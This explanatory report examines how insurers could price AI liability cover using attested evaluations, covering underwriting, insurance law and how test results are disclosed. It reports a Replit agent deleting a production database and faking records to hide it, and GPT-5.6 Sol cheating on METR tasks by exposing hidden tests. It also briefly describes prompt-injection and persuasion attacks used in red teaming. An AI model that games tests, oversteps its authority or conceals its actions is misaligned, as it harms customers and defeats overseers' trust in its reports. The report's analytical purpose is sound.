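# Insurance as a lever for AI safety: how insurers can require disclosure of AI evaluations, and where this fails

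## How insurance works and what an attestation is

Insurance is a contract in which a person or company pays a fixed sum, the premium, and an insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they occur. The insurer usually wants facts about the buyer first, such as how old the wiring in a warehouse is, how many miles a driver covers in a year, or whether staff need a second password to log in. The buyer supplies many of these facts in an attestation, a signed statement about its practices or test results that someone else relies on. An attestation is premium-linked when the price, terms or availability of a policy depends on it. Some lawyers, economists and insurers now propose premium-linked attestations for artificial intelligence. A company that builds or uses AI systems would have to tell its insurer how it tests them, and prove it, to get cover or a lower premium.

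Safety rules depend on information. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that in various fields private insurers gather and use such information better than governments do. Insurers can also use their contracts to demand information that no statute yet requires, but only from companies that want cover.

### One policy, from application to renewal

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent, a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and acts on them. Online shops use the agent to answer customers and issue refunds. The company wants cover in case the agent makes a costly mistake and a shop sues. Its application goes to an underwriter, who assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it and on what terms. The underwriter may work for the insurer or for a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies for an insurer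 while the insurer pays the claims. Such firms are common in new lines of insurance, where established insurers often lack technical staff.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, list what an underwriter should ask about an agent. Does it deal with customers or only with staff? Does it recommend actions or carry them out? Who in the company manages AI risk, and can that person explain the safeguards? (Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover, so he has a commercial interest in this market.)

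Suppose an underwriter estimates that the chance of a covered loss this year is one in fifty, and that its likely cost to the insurer is $2 million. The expected loss is then 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000. The insurer adds its expenses, a profit and a charge for the capital it must hold against bad years, and quotes a premium of $60,000. The policy has a limit of $5 million, which is the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible of $100,000, which is the part of a loss that the company pays first. The policy also has exclusions, which are clauses that remove whole kinds of loss from coverage. Most general liability policies exclude harm that the buyer expected or intended.

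In the seventh month, the agent starts promising shoppers refunds that none of the shops allow, and one shop sues for $1.1 million. The company notifies the insurer, whose claims adjuster investigates, decides whether the policy covers the loss, and negotiates a settlement. If the shop recovers the full sum, the company pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $1 million. If the shop had won $8 million, the insurer would have paid only up to its limit, and the company would have owed the rest.

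Whether a policy covers a claim can depend on when the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while the policy runs or in an agreed reporting period afterwards. An occurrence-based policy covers incidents that happen during the policy period, no matter how late the claim arrives, so insurers paid heavily for asbestos exposures of the 1950s and 1960s decades later.

Most commercial policies run for a year. At renewal the underwriter looks at the claim, asks what the company has changed, and may raise the premium, add a condition or decline to renew. The insurer also watches its loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premiums. Fifty policies like this one bring in $3 million and should produce about one $2 million claim a year, a loss ratio of 67 per cent. A second claim that year would raise it to 133 per cent. This calculation assumes that the fifty companies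 fail independently. If all their agents run on the same underlying model, one fault can produce many claims at once, which insurers call accumulation risk.

### Which policies an AI loss may fall under

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, while liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. One AI failure can involve both. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that ignored an order to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to hide it. A business that loses its database has a first-party loss. If it sues the agent's maker, the maker can make a liability claim to its own insurer. Air Canada's loss was a liability from the start, because a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

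Four kinds of business policy are the likeliest to pay for such losses.

| Policy | What it covers | An AI loss that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware, network outages and the cost of responding to them | An attacker hides instructions in an email, and an agent that reads it leaks customer records |
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions | Mistakes and negligence in the buyer's services; a version exists for technology products | A refund agent makes false promises and a client sues its maker |
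| Commercial general liability | Claims for bodily injury, property damage and personal injury | A chatbot gives dangerous advice and a user comes to harm |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims of mismanagement or misleading disclosure against a company's leaders, and often the company | Shareholders sue over exaggerated statements about what the company's AI could do |

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) adds media liability and employment practices liability, which covers cases such as a hiring tool that discriminates. A policy can cover an AI loss without mentioning AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and many have begun to write exclusions to prevent it.

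### Why an insurer asks how the buyer behaves

The $40,000 of expected loss may be an average over companies that differ widely. Say half the applicants test their agents carefully and cost the insurer $20,000 a year each, while the other half hardly test at all and cost $60,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone on the basis of $40,000. The careful companies are then paying for twice their own risk, and some go without cover. The careless ones stay because they pay less than their expected losses. This adverse selection pushes the average cost towards $60,000, so the insurer raises the premium and more of the careful companies leave.

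Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose one of the careless companies could test as thoroughly as the careful ones for $25,000 a year, cutting its expected losses from $60,000 to $20,000. It would gain $15,000 if it were uninsured. But if it has a policy with a fixed premium, most of the $40,000 saving goes to the insurer, so the company has little reason to pay for the testing.

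If the insurer offered a $30,000 discount to a company that proves it tests, the company would come out $5,000 ahead and the insurer $10,000 ahead. Careful companies would also have a reason to stay. If the insurer didn't require proof, a company could collect the discount without testing.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes two problems with insuring AI agents under a policy that charges every user of a product the same rate. Insured users may use their agents in higher-stakes settings, and high-risk users buy high coverage limits while low-risk users drop out.

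### The insurer's tools

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff (2013) sort what liability insurers do about these problems into seven kinds of activity, from pricing to support for public safety rules. For AI, the most important kinds work through individual insurance policies.

Price is the most familiar way for insurers to influence companies. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even a crude premium, based only on a company's size and sector, makes the company pay more as it does more of a risky activity. But such a premium doesn't reward the company for doing the same activity more carefully. To reward care, the insurer needs to know something about the company's precautions.

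The buyer still has money at stake because it pays the deductible on each loss and any amount above the policy's limit. An insurer can also make cover conditional on a practice, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). It can inspect, by sending an engineer to a plant or tracking a driver through a device in the car. It can refuse to insure at all, which is a serious threat where clients, lenders or the law require cover. After a loss, it can deny the claim if the buyer broke the policy's terms. If the application contained materially false statements, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from its start.

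Insurers have an advantage over consultants who give the same safety advice because insurers "bond" it, in Baker and Swedloff's word. If a covered loss occurs, the insurer pays whether its advice was good or bad, while a consultant's client has to prove negligence to recover money.

Insurers may not use these tools. Baker and Swedloff summarise a study by Baker and Sean Griffith, which found that insurers selling directors' and officers' cover to public companies gave no discounts for specific precautions and did not make cover depend on any. A senior figure in the industry recalled that a customer sent back a detailed set of safety recommendations: "They didn't want it. And they didn't want it in their files." Baker and Griffith attribute this to executives, who buy the cover with shareholders' money and do not want an insurer interfering in how they run the company. An AI developer's executives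 could feel the same about an insurer that asks for test results.

### When insurance reduces harm

Whether insurance makes anyone safer depends on two quantities. Call the harm that an insurer's tools prevent *R*, and the extra harm that arises because cover weakens the buyer's incentives *M*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, speaks of a "net regulatory effect" when *R* is greater than *M*. The comparison is with a world in which the same companies have no insurance and face only the courts, the market and their own self-interest. (Trout did this research before he joined his present employer, which did not fund it.)

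By this measure the discount in the example achieves nothing, because it only returns the company to the testing it would have paid for without insurance. Sceptics say that most of what insurers do just corrects a problem that insurance created, and Trout concedes that they have a point. He replies that many companies take too little care even without insurance. A company with $1 million in assets that could cause $50 million of damage is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay what a court might award, so it has little reason to worry about the last $49 million. An insurer that has promised to pay the whole sum has a strong reason to worry about it. Similarly, a fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner tends to ignore that benefit, but an insurer of the whole street takes it into account.

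The evidence from driving is mixed. Trout cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. He also cites Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, who found that safer drivers tended to accept monitoring by their insurer in exchange for a possible discount, and became 30 per cent safer still once monitored. Their improvement is good evidence that monitoring reduces moral hazard, but because these drivers already had insurance, it is little guide to how they would have driven without it.

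Liability insurance covers what a client owes under a court judgment or settlement, which can be much less than the harm the client caused. Good lawyers or missing records can reduce that amount without preventing any accidents. Trout expects insurers to choose legal manoeuvres when these cost less than prevention, and he calls this the most severe way in which regulation by insurance fails. The danger is clear for AI, because a thorough test report is also a record of what the company knew.

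### Statement, audit report and certificate

An attestation can be an AI company's own statement to its insurer, a report from an outside evaluator, or a certificate that the company meets a standard. These are like the seller's word, a mechanic's report and a roadworthiness certificate in a used-car sale.

The company's own statement is usually a signed questionnaire. It costs little, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer such forms incorrectly, some through misunderstanding and some on purpose. An annual form also describes the company only at the time it was filled in.

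To write an audit report, an independent auditor compares the company's records, or the system itself, with stated criteria and describes the findings. The report can contain scores, failures and reservations. Its depth depends on how much access the company gives the auditor.

A certificate formally recognises that a company or product meets a standard, and it often follows an audit. It reduces the audit's findings to a pass, which is convenient for customers but gives an underwriter little information. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that trades autonomously for a brokerage with one that summarises internal documents for a law firm. The two might have the same model and safeguards, but their likely losses differ greatly. An underwriter therefore still wants to see the audit report and know how the buyer will use the system.

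The quality of the examiner matters too. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom sell AI assurance, but according to Trout and colleagues, few if any are certified by the national accreditation service. These firms also lose little money when they are wrong. An insurer that relies on a bad audit may have to pay more claims, so it has a reason to choose auditors carefully.

### Evaluations and red teaming

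The test results in an AI attestation come mostly from evaluations and red teaming. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how often it fails or how it behaves. To evaluate the refund agent, a tester could give it 1,000 ordinary customer questions with known right answers and count the mistakes. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The tester might spend an afternoon trying to persuade the agent to issue a forbidden refund, by posing as a manager or by hiding an instruction in an uploaded receipt. Repeated attempts are useful in red teaming. Trout and colleagues warn that refusals that hold at the first message often weaken by the tenth.

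If an agent makes three mistakes on 1,000 test questions, and those questions resemble the ones customers ask, an underwriter can estimate about 600 mistakes in a year of 200,000 conversations and price the policy accordingly. Red teaming seldom yields a usable failure rate, because attackers are not a random sample of customers, but it can show how bad a failure might get. An agent that answered 997 questions correctly may still refund any amount to someone who knows how to trick it.

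Benchmarks are standard test sets that anyone can run on many models. They allow comparison between systems, but Trout and colleagues find them less useful for pricing a particular deployment. All of these results also become outdated quickly, as developers update their models and attackers find new methods from one month to the next. Some standards for AI agents therefore require new technical tests every quarter, while ordinary insurance questionnaires are annual.

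## How an attestation is written into a policy and priced

Suppose the maker of the refund agent has grown, and its agent now holds 1 million conversations a year. An insurer offers the company liability cover for $200,000 a year, or for $150,000 if it attests to certain safeguards and has an outside auditor confirm them. (Every figure for this company is invented.) The offer works only if the insurer writes the attestation into the application or the policy in words that a court will enforce, and the discount must justify the cost of proving the safeguards are in place.

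### From the question to the renewal

The process begins with a question on an application form. The 2026 *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* from At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, is 17 pages long and opens with the applicant's revenue, staff numbers and web domains. Insurers have not yet agreed what to ask about AI. Sellers reported in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that British cyber insurers know their clients' use of AI exposes them to claims, but have no standard question about it.

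An insurer needs to ask a question whose answer it can check later, and "Is your AI secure?" would only get an opinion. Trout and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that could supply a better question. Under the "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process input from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes inside the company. The refund agent has all three, because it reads customers' uploads, sees their orders and issues refunds. An insurer could therefore ask whether a person approves every refund above $500, then check the answer against the company's logs.

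A finance director or insurance manager who ran none of the tests often signs the form. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* advises companies to keep the people who buy their insurance fully informed about how the business uses AI. The signatory's ignorance may not protect the company. An Illinois statute, for example, covers false statements made on the insured's behalf as well as the insured's own. The state's Supreme Court stressed this point in a ruling reported by Claims Journal (2015).

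The United Kingdom's *Insurance Act 2015* treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, and says it ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. A red-team report in an engineer's folder would probably count as knowledge, and so might a weakness that an executive suspected and deliberately chose not to confirm. But the Act seems to require a company only to search existing information, not to run new tests, so an insurer that wants test results should ask for them.

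The company attaches its evidence. Trout and colleagues suggest logs of tests before release and incidents afterwards, proof that the company can return to an earlier version of the agent, and figures on how often human reviewers override it. An insurer that relies on an audit report should make it part of the written application. Section 154 of the Illinois Insurance Code, *Misrepresentations and false warranties*, allows a false statement to defeat a policy only if the statement appears in the policy, an attachment to it or the written application, so a claim made only in a sales presentation would not be enough.

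The insurer can check the evidence by questioning the auditor, repeating a sample of the tests or hiring its own evaluator. Trout and colleagues concede that this is too laborious for small customers. They hope model providers will eventually confirm some facts automatically, such as which model version a customer runs and whether the customer has switched off the content filter. After a loss, the claims adjuster also compares what the company did with what it had said it would do. This comparison needs records of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, so an insurer has good reason to require them from the start.

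If the evidence satisfies the underwriter, the insurer can make the attestation a condition of cover or use it to set the price. A condition suits a cheap safeguard that every customer can adopt, such as keeping logs. An expensive safeguard is better reflected in the price, because each customer can then decide whether it is worth having. Trout and colleagues give the example of strict technical controls that make sense in financial services but may be excessive where less is at stake.

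The answers can become outdated within weeks. The British duty to disclose applies before the contract begins and again when the parties change it, so an insurer that wants updates in between has to write a clause requiring them. Law360's article advises businesses to be explicit about any such duty. For the refund agent, a clause could require the company to give notice within 14 days if it changes the underlying model, gives the agent a new power or turns off a safeguard. New York restricts cancellation during the policy period, but section 3426 of its Insurance Law allows it in some cases, including when a breach of a policy condition substantially increases the hazard or a change substantially increases the risk.

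The agent may also fail a test during the year. Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. A company that fixes the faults keeps its certificate and terms, and one that doesn't may face a different premium or lose its cover at renewal. If the company has promised that its agent will always pass, a failed test immediately puts it in breach, which gives it a reason not to test. A promise to test every quarter, report failures and repair them within 30 days avoids this problem.

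The company makes its statements again at renewal, and last year's answers may no longer be true. The insurer can also change its terms. The National Law Review warns that a renewal can exclude AI risks, cap them at a lower limit, attach special conditions or move them to a separate endorsement (an amendment to the policy). In a flyer for risk managers, the insurer Chubb suggests asking before renewal what evidence of governance improves the outcome.

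### Representations, warranties and conditions

"We test our agent every quarter" could be a description of the company's current practice or a promise for the coming year, and the law treats the two differently.

A representation is a statement that persuades the insurer to make the contract. Section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law, *Representations by the insured*, limits the term to statements of past or present fact, such as "In March the agent made three mistakes on 1,000 test questions". The British Act also covers statements of expectation or belief. The company only has to make these in good faith, whereas a material statement of fact has to be substantially correct. An insurer therefore gets more from a test result than from a statement like "we believe our agent is safe".

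The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Lonham v Scotbeef*, defines a warranty as a promise that something will or will not be done, or that a state of affairs exists or will exist. A promise to red-team the agent every quarter could be a warranty. A condition precedent is something that must be true or happen before the insurer owes anything. For example, a policy could pay for a mistaken refund only if the company has kept the log of the conversation. The categories overlap, and New York's section 3106, *Warranty defined; effect of breach*, defines a warranty as a kind of condition precedent.

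British insurers used to turn every answer on an application form into a warranty by adding a clause that made the answers the "basis of the contract". One wrong answer then released the insurer from every claim, even if it had made no difference to the underwriting decision. The Insurance Act 2015 abolished these clauses for business insurance, as earlier legislation had done for consumer insurance, and the parties cannot agree to restore them. But insurers can still write specific warranties into their policies, according to the government's explanatory notes to the Act.

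Breach of a warranty used to end a British insurer's liability for good, but now it suspends cover until the company puts the breach right. Suppose the refund agent's quarterly test is due on 30 June and the company runs it on 20 July. The insurer would not have to pay for a false promise the agent made on 10 July, even if the shop didn't suffer the loss until September. The insurer would again be liable for mistakes made after 20 July, provided the late test had brought the risk back to what the parties had agreed.

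There is an exception for breaches that could have had no bearing on the loss. In the notes' example, a building floods after its owner fitted the wrong window locks, and the insurer should still pay for the flood. An AI company that had missed a test for hidden instructions in uploaded files could try the same argument after its agent misquoted a price to an ordinary customer. It would have to prove that missing the test could not have increased the risk of that loss. In New York, a breach counts only if it materially increases the risk of loss. If the policy covers several distinct kinds of loss, the breach defeats cover only for the kinds it affects.

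The insurer's liability in a dispute over spoiled meat depended on these categories. D&S Storage, which stored goods for the beef producer Scotbeef, belonged to a trade federation whose standard terms limited liability to £250 per tonne. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Appeal landmark Insurance Act 2015 guidance on conditions precedent* (2025) describes the dispute over those terms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Breach of warranty and condition precedent means no liability for insurer*, the Court of Appeal found that the policy clauses were both promises about the future and conditions precedent, and that the insurer was not liable. Had the clauses been representations, the insurer would have had only the Act's milder remedies. D&S was already in liquidation, so Scotbeef stood to lose from the ruling. An insurer that refuses a claim because the policyholder broke a promise about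 AI testing could likewise leave an injured customer uncompensated if the policyholder is insolvent.

The law firm Kennedys, in *Court of Appeal distinguishes between conditions precedent and representations*, concludes that conditions precedent still work if insurers draft them clearly and keep them separate from representations. An AI policy would therefore list past test results separately from the tests the company promises to run.

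### What happens when a statement is false

In the United States, the consequences of a false statement vary by state. In New York, it defeats a policy only if it was material, meaning that the insurer would have refused to make "such contract" had it known the truth. In *Arch Specialty Insurance Company v Kam Cheung Construction, Inc* (2013), a New York appeals court held that a false statement is material even if the insurer would still have offered cover, but at a higher premium, and it upheld a ruling that the policy was void. Barclay Damon's *Policy Void for Innocent Material Misrepresentation in Application* (2008) says that under long-standing New York law, a material misstatement voids a policy from its beginning even if it was innocent.

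Illinois gives the insurer two routes. It can show that the applicant meant to deceive it, or that the false statement materially affected its acceptance of the risk or the hazard it took on. (Travelers sued in Illinois in 2022 to rescind a cyber policy over a false statement about multi-factor authentication.)

California's code seems to apply to promises as well. Under section 359, if a representation, "whether affirmative or promissory", is false in a material point, the insurer can rescind from the time the representation becomes false. A company that promised quarterly tests could therefore lose its cover from the first quarter it missed. Section 331 also lets an insurer rescind for concealment, intentional or not.

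The British Act begins with a similar test and then grades the penalty. A fact is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement, and the actual insurer must show that it would have refused the contract or made it on different terms. *Insurance Act 2015, Schedule 1* then sets out the remedies. If the company knew its presentation was wrong or did not care, the insurer may avoid the contract (the British term for rescinding it) and keep the premium. For an honest or merely careless mistake, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done:

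- If it would have refused the risk, it may avoid the contract but must return the premium.
- If it would have added an exclusion or a higher deductible, the contract applies as if it contained that term.
- If it would have charged more, it may reduce the claim in proportion.

The government's explanatory notes to the schedule give the example of an insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £15,000. The insurer may reduce the claim by a third because it received only two thirds of the proper premium. The last two remedies can apply together.

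Suppose the refund company paid a $150,000 premium because it wrongly attested to the safeguards, when the correct premium was $200,000. It then has a covered claim of $1 million, ignoring the deductible.

| Law and circumstances | What the insurer must pay | What happens to the premium |
|---|---|---|
| New York, honest but material mistake | Nothing, because the policy is void | The insurer usually returns it |
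| UK, honest mistake; the insurer would have charged $200,000 | $750,000 | The insurer keeps it |
| UK, honest mistake; the insurer would have refused cover | Nothing | The insurer must return it |
| UK, deliberate or reckless statement | Nothing | The insurer may keep it |

New York's rule puts a $1 million claim at risk over a $50,000 difference in premium. That gives companies a strong reason to check their answers, but a cautious company might prefer to pay the full premium and attest to nothing. The British rule treats honest mistakes more leniently, but it may not do enough to discourage carelessness. Because premiums exceed average claims, a company that underpays by a quarter and has its claims cut by a quarter saves more than it loses on average. The main deterrent is the risk that a court will find the company reckless.

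Both systems require the insurer to prove what it would have done had it known the truth. New York admits evidence of how the insurer treats similar applicants. A ruling summarised in New York Appellate Digest's *Criteria for Rescission of a Life Insurance Policy* requires the insurer to produce documents such as its underwriting manuals if it wants to establish, without a jury, that a misstatement was material. In Britain, policyholders may challenge insurers' pricing models, according to Weightmans' *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation*. Such challenges could be hard to answer in a new field such as AI. An underwriter who gave a discount because the test report looked reassuring would struggle to prove what they would have charged after a worse one, so an insurer that means to enforce attestations needs written rules that link test results to prices.

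### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula that could serve as such a rule:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is what an average failure costs the insurer, probability is the chance of a failure per interaction, and exposure is the number of interactions. Together they give the expected loss, which the remaining terms adjust. These are the invented values for the refund agent:

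| Term | Where the number could come from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Past incidents; red teaming for the worst cases | $50,000 a failure |
| Probability | Evaluations now, claims records later | 1 in 500,000 interactions |
| Exposure | Usage data; failing that, company size or revenue | 1,000,000 interactions a year |
| System factor | Safeguards and design | 1.0 |
| Sector factor | The industry in which the agent works | 1.2 |
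| Accumulation loading | The chance that one fault hits many policyholders | 1.25 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's own target | 25 per cent |

The insurer expects two failures a year, costing $100,000 in total. The three factors raise this to $150,000, and dividing by 0.75 gives a premium of $200,000. The formula has no term for the insurer's expenses, so the remaining 25 per cent of the premium has to cover them as well.

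Severity is the easiest term to estimate, because many AI failures cost about as much as the human mistakes they resemble. Trout and colleagues expect a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text to create about the same legal liability as an employee who does so.

The probability of a paid loss is harder to estimate. If the agent makes three mistakes per 1,000 conversations, it makes 3,000 a year, yet the insurer expects to pay for only two, or about one in 1,500. An evaluation can measure how often the agent makes mistakes, but the insurer needs claims records to learn how many will cost it money. A test of ordinary size is also too small to detect such rare failures directly. If 1,000 test conversations produce no costly failure, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), which is 1,500 times the rate in the example. Ruling out a rate above one in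 500,000 with the same confidence would take about 1.5 million conversations without a costly failure.

Evaluations are therefore better for comparing systems than for setting the absolute level of a premium. If the company halves its agent's mistake rate and the same share of mistakes leads to claims, the premium should halve too. Trout and colleagues stress that evaluations measure the current system, while claims records describe older systems and average over companies with very different safeguards.

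Attested safeguards earn a discount through the system factor. Trout and colleagues want insurers to distinguish between defences that look similar on a form. For example, some defences against hidden instructions provide a guarantee by keeping an agent's commands separate from the data it reads. Others try to recognise suspicious text, and a creative attacker can evade them. But an underwriter has to avoid counting a safeguard twice. If the evaluators tested the agent with its filters on, the measured probability already includes the filters' benefit.

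Trout and colleagues consider accumulation the most uncertain part of the price. They think this risk is currently low or that exclusions can manage it, but they expect that to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers. One customer's attestation may do little about a fault in a model that thousands of others also use. The formula multiplies its terms, so a discount for good safeguards also reduces the accumulation charge, even if those safeguards would not help against a shared fault.

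### Whether an audit pays for itself

Suppose the attested safeguards lower the system factor from 1.0 to 0.75, which reduces the premium from $200,000 to $150,000. If the audit costs $80,000, the company spends $30,000 more on the audit than it saves on the premium. A 25 per cent discount covers the cost of this audit only when the undiscounted premium is at least $320,000.

Cyber insurers offer discounts of at most about 25 per cent for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineering reports, and a discount of that size would save the refund company $80,000. The problem is worse for small firms. When the company was smaller, its premium was $60,000, so a 25 per cent discount would have saved it only $15,000.

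The insurer is unlikely to make up the difference. Its margin falls from $50,000 to $37,500 when it grants the discount, because the formula sets the margin as a share of the premium. The audit may also not be worth its cost. In this example the safeguards reduce the insurer's expected losses, including the accumulation charge, by $37,500, less than half the cost of the audit. The audit is worthwhile for society only if it brings benefits that the premium leaves out, such as preventing harm above the policy limit or harm for which nobody sues.

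A company may have other reasons to pay, though. The insurer can refuse to cover an unaudited agent, leaving the company to weigh spending $80,000 against going without insurance. It can also reserve its higher limits for audited customers. A company that wants $20 million of cover and can get only $5 million without an audit may care little about the discount.

Customers that demand proof of insurance can matter even more. If a bank won't use the refund agent unless its maker is insured, a contract that brings in $40,000 of profit more than covers the $30,000 gap. The same audit report may also earn discounts on other policies or reassure other customers. But a company that mainly wants a document to show its customers will look for the cheapest audit its insurer accepts.

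### What limits the terms

An insurer cannot always use such a formula immediately. Insurance in the United States is regulated mainly by the states, and an admitted (state-licensed) insurer generally has to file its rates and policy forms with the regulator. Some states require approval before use, others let the insurer start using them at once, and many relax the rules for large commercial customers. State law usually requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The last requirement means that price differences should reflect differences in expected losses or costs.

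That is a problem for a discount based on AI tests, because few claims exist to show that companies with better results cost less to insure. An insurer could start with a modest adjustment, since many states let underwriters use their judgement to move a filed commercial rate up or down, often by as much as 25 per cent, for features such as management quality and safety measures. But if the test changes every quarter, the insurer may have to keep amending its filing.

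Surplus lines insurers aren't licensed in the customer's state and sell through specially licensed brokers, mainly for risks that admitted insurers won't take. They generally don't have to file their rates or forms, so they can change their questions and discounts as quickly as evaluators change their tests. This makes surplus lines a natural place to try out AI attestations. Buyers get less protection, because the state guaranty fund that pays claims when an admitted insurer fails usually doesn't cover these policies. A broker may also have to show that admitted insurers declined the risk, although federal law waives this for many large commercial buyers.

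Filing can also reveal an insurer's method to its rivals. The Illinois Department of Insurance's checklist for liability insurers warns that all filings are public records unless the state's Insurance Code provides otherwise, and that the code's only exception for trade secrets concerns credit information in personal insurance. A rival could therefore read which evaluations earn a discount and copy the list. This might help a common measurement standard spread, but it gives each insurer less reason to pay for developing one. A surplus lines insurer can keep its method private, but then outsiders can't judge whether its discounts follow the evidence. AI companies may also refuse to hand over a detailed red-team report without a confidentiality agreement, because it can serve as instructions for attacking the product.

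Insurers could share the cost by agreeing on common requirements. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to write model application forms and a standard scoring schedule for agents. They also want reinsurers, which insure insurers, to encourage or require minimum checks. Competition law limits such cooperation. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from most federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

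The Supreme Court considered that boundary in Hartford Fire Insurance v. California (1993), after nineteen states accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to narrow the standard general liability policy. It held that agreeing to sell a type of cover only on certain terms is not in itself a boycott, but that refusing unrelated business to force those terms on others is. By that reasoning, insurers that agreed to require the same AI tests before selling AI cover would be less likely to be found to have organized a boycott than insurers that also withheld fire cover from companies that refused the tests. State competition law could still apply to both groups.

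Insurers have less protection from competition law in Europe. The European Union once exempted their joint rules on testing and approving security devices, but it let that exemption lapse in 2010. Insurers there that want a shared test for AI agents have to judge for themselves whether their agreement complies with competition law.

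## What an attestation about AI evaluations must disclose

An insurer that bases a price on a test result needs to know how the testers arrived at it. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported three different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of software tasks, and considered none of them robust (METR, 2026).

METR was estimating the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon would finish about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually a smaller share of longer ones.

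GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range that these tasks can measure reliably.

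A confidence interval would not have warned an underwriter about this, because it reflects chance variation under one scoring rule, and the interval for METR's usual rule stops well short of 71 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so an underwriter who heard only that figure would have considered GPT-5.6 Sol roughly equal to Opus 4.6. The underwriter would also have missed the cheating, which may matter more to an insurer than the time horizon does, because an agent that exploits flaws in a test might also exploit flaws in a shop's refund rules.

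A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model each problem and manages what the model remembers. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

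Both scores are correct. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed. A score quoted without its harness can mislead. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on such settings. An underwriter assessing a product needs a score from the software that the product uses.

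### The facts that must come with a score

An attestation should therefore begin by identifying the model version, its harness, the tools it could use and the safeguards that were on. Safeguards are easy to overlook when comparing results. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0 per cent. An underwriter would want to know whether Astra also ran without production safeguards, because if it didn't, the two figures are not comparable.

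The underwriter needs to know what was in the test set and whether it resembles the work the agent does for customers. The attestation should also give the number of runs, the scoring rule and the uncertainty in the result. The scoring rule has to cover cases such as cheating, refusals and unfinished tasks. If the choice of rule changes the result much, as it did for METR, the company should report it under each rule.

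An attestation must also disclose who tested the model and what access they had. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version that METR calls "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood this review to be about secrets and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An insurer should ask about any such right, because good results are weaker evidence if the company could have suppressed bad ones.

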